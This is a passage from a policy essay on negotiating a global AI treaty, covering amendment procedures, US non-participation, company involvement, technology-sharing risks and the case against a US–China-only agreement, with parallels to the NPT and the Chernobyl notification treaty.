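Annexes would not speed up the first negotiation or the ratifications that follow. States could apply the treaty provisionally while ratification is under way, as many did with the 1994 seabed agreement. A quick procedure for annexes also weakens consent, because a majority could bind a state to a limit it voted against. A right to opt out would prevent this, but the states most eager to deploy the technology would be the most likely to use it.

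Ball suggests regulating the companies at the frontier, rather than models above a fixed size, as another way to keep rules from going out of date. He argues that today's most advanced models will soon be ordinary. A treaty could likewise list companies and cover everything they build, including models they never release.

Diplomats can also move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. It took effect in October. The treaty imposed few obligations, and the IAEA already existed to draft it. A treaty on reporting AI incidents could be just as narrow, but no comparable agency exists for AI.

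### What if the United States stays out?

The US government has rejected global regulation of AI, so it would probably oppose a committee or refuse to sign any treaty the committee drafted. Other states could still put pressure on American companies. Ho and colleagues suggest that states refuse AI products from countries that do not meet common standards, much as they can refuse flights from countries with poor aviation safety.

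The countries that refused the products would lose access to some of the best models. Like the EU's AI Act, a refusal would also do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research, and that model could matter more than anything the company sells abroad.

Slow treaty-making helps a little here, because a committee that started in 2027 and took five years would finish in 2032, more than three years after President Trump's term ends. A later US government might want to join, and the text would be ready. But without American negotiators, the text might contain terms that no US government would accept. The Law of the Sea Convention ended up with such terms even though the United States took part in the talks.

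### Companies at the negotiating table

Private companies hold most of the knowledge that a committee would need. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes international organisations such as the UN as "often ill-suited" to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. This handicap can be reduced. At the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, employer and union delegates vote on treaties alongside governments. An Assembly committee could at least let developers attend and submit evidence without a vote.

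A treaty can still reach companies through the laws of their host states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already requires states to take precautions against AI that threatens life, whether a government or a company builds it. That argument is stronger for people inside the host state than for those abroad, because states dispute how far their human rights duties extend beyond their borders.

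Ball would instead have governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several competing bodies might adapt faster than one international agency. But people in other countries harmed by that misuse might find it harder to sue the developer, and would have had no say in the arrangement.

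### Could rivals use the committee against the leader?

CNews reports that Western representatives objected most to the parts of Russia's November draft on sharing technology and helping development. The report's main source is a Russian diplomat, and the objections Western states made in public were mostly procedural. Still, the United States has reason to worry about such provisions. President Trump told the Assembly in September that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there, and it would have only one of 193 votes in a committee.

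Sharing a technology for peaceful purposes can spread dangerous abilities. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Ho and colleagues raise the same concern about the collaborative they propose, because the most useful AI models may also be the easiest to misuse.

The voting rule offers some protection. Russia's draft received 58% of the yes and no votes, so it would have failed if the committee had required a two-thirds majority. A treaty also cannot take technology from a state that has not joined it. And "access" can mean using a model over the internet, where the developer can still refuse dangerous requests, rather than receiving a copy.

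The complaint that limits would slow the leader most is harder to answer, because any cap on the most capable models restrains whoever has them. The leader might still accept a cap if its rivals had to admit the same inspectors, particularly if its lead were small or it feared an accident in a rival's laboratory.

### The case against a small club

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. The rest would bear much of the risk without having consented to the rules. The two governments also share an interest in staying ahead of other countries, so they could agree on standards that an Indian or European newcomer would struggle to meet, even if they did little for safety.

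The NPT began in a similar way. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other states won some changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. It allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them. Nearly every state eventually joined, but China and France waited until 1992. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, built nuclear weapons outside it, and so did Pakistan.

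A US–China agreement on AI could reduce this risk by giving later members a vote on changes to the agreement and the same incident warnings that the founders receive. If it offered them only duties, countries with their own ambitions in AI might stay out, as India stayed out of the NPT.
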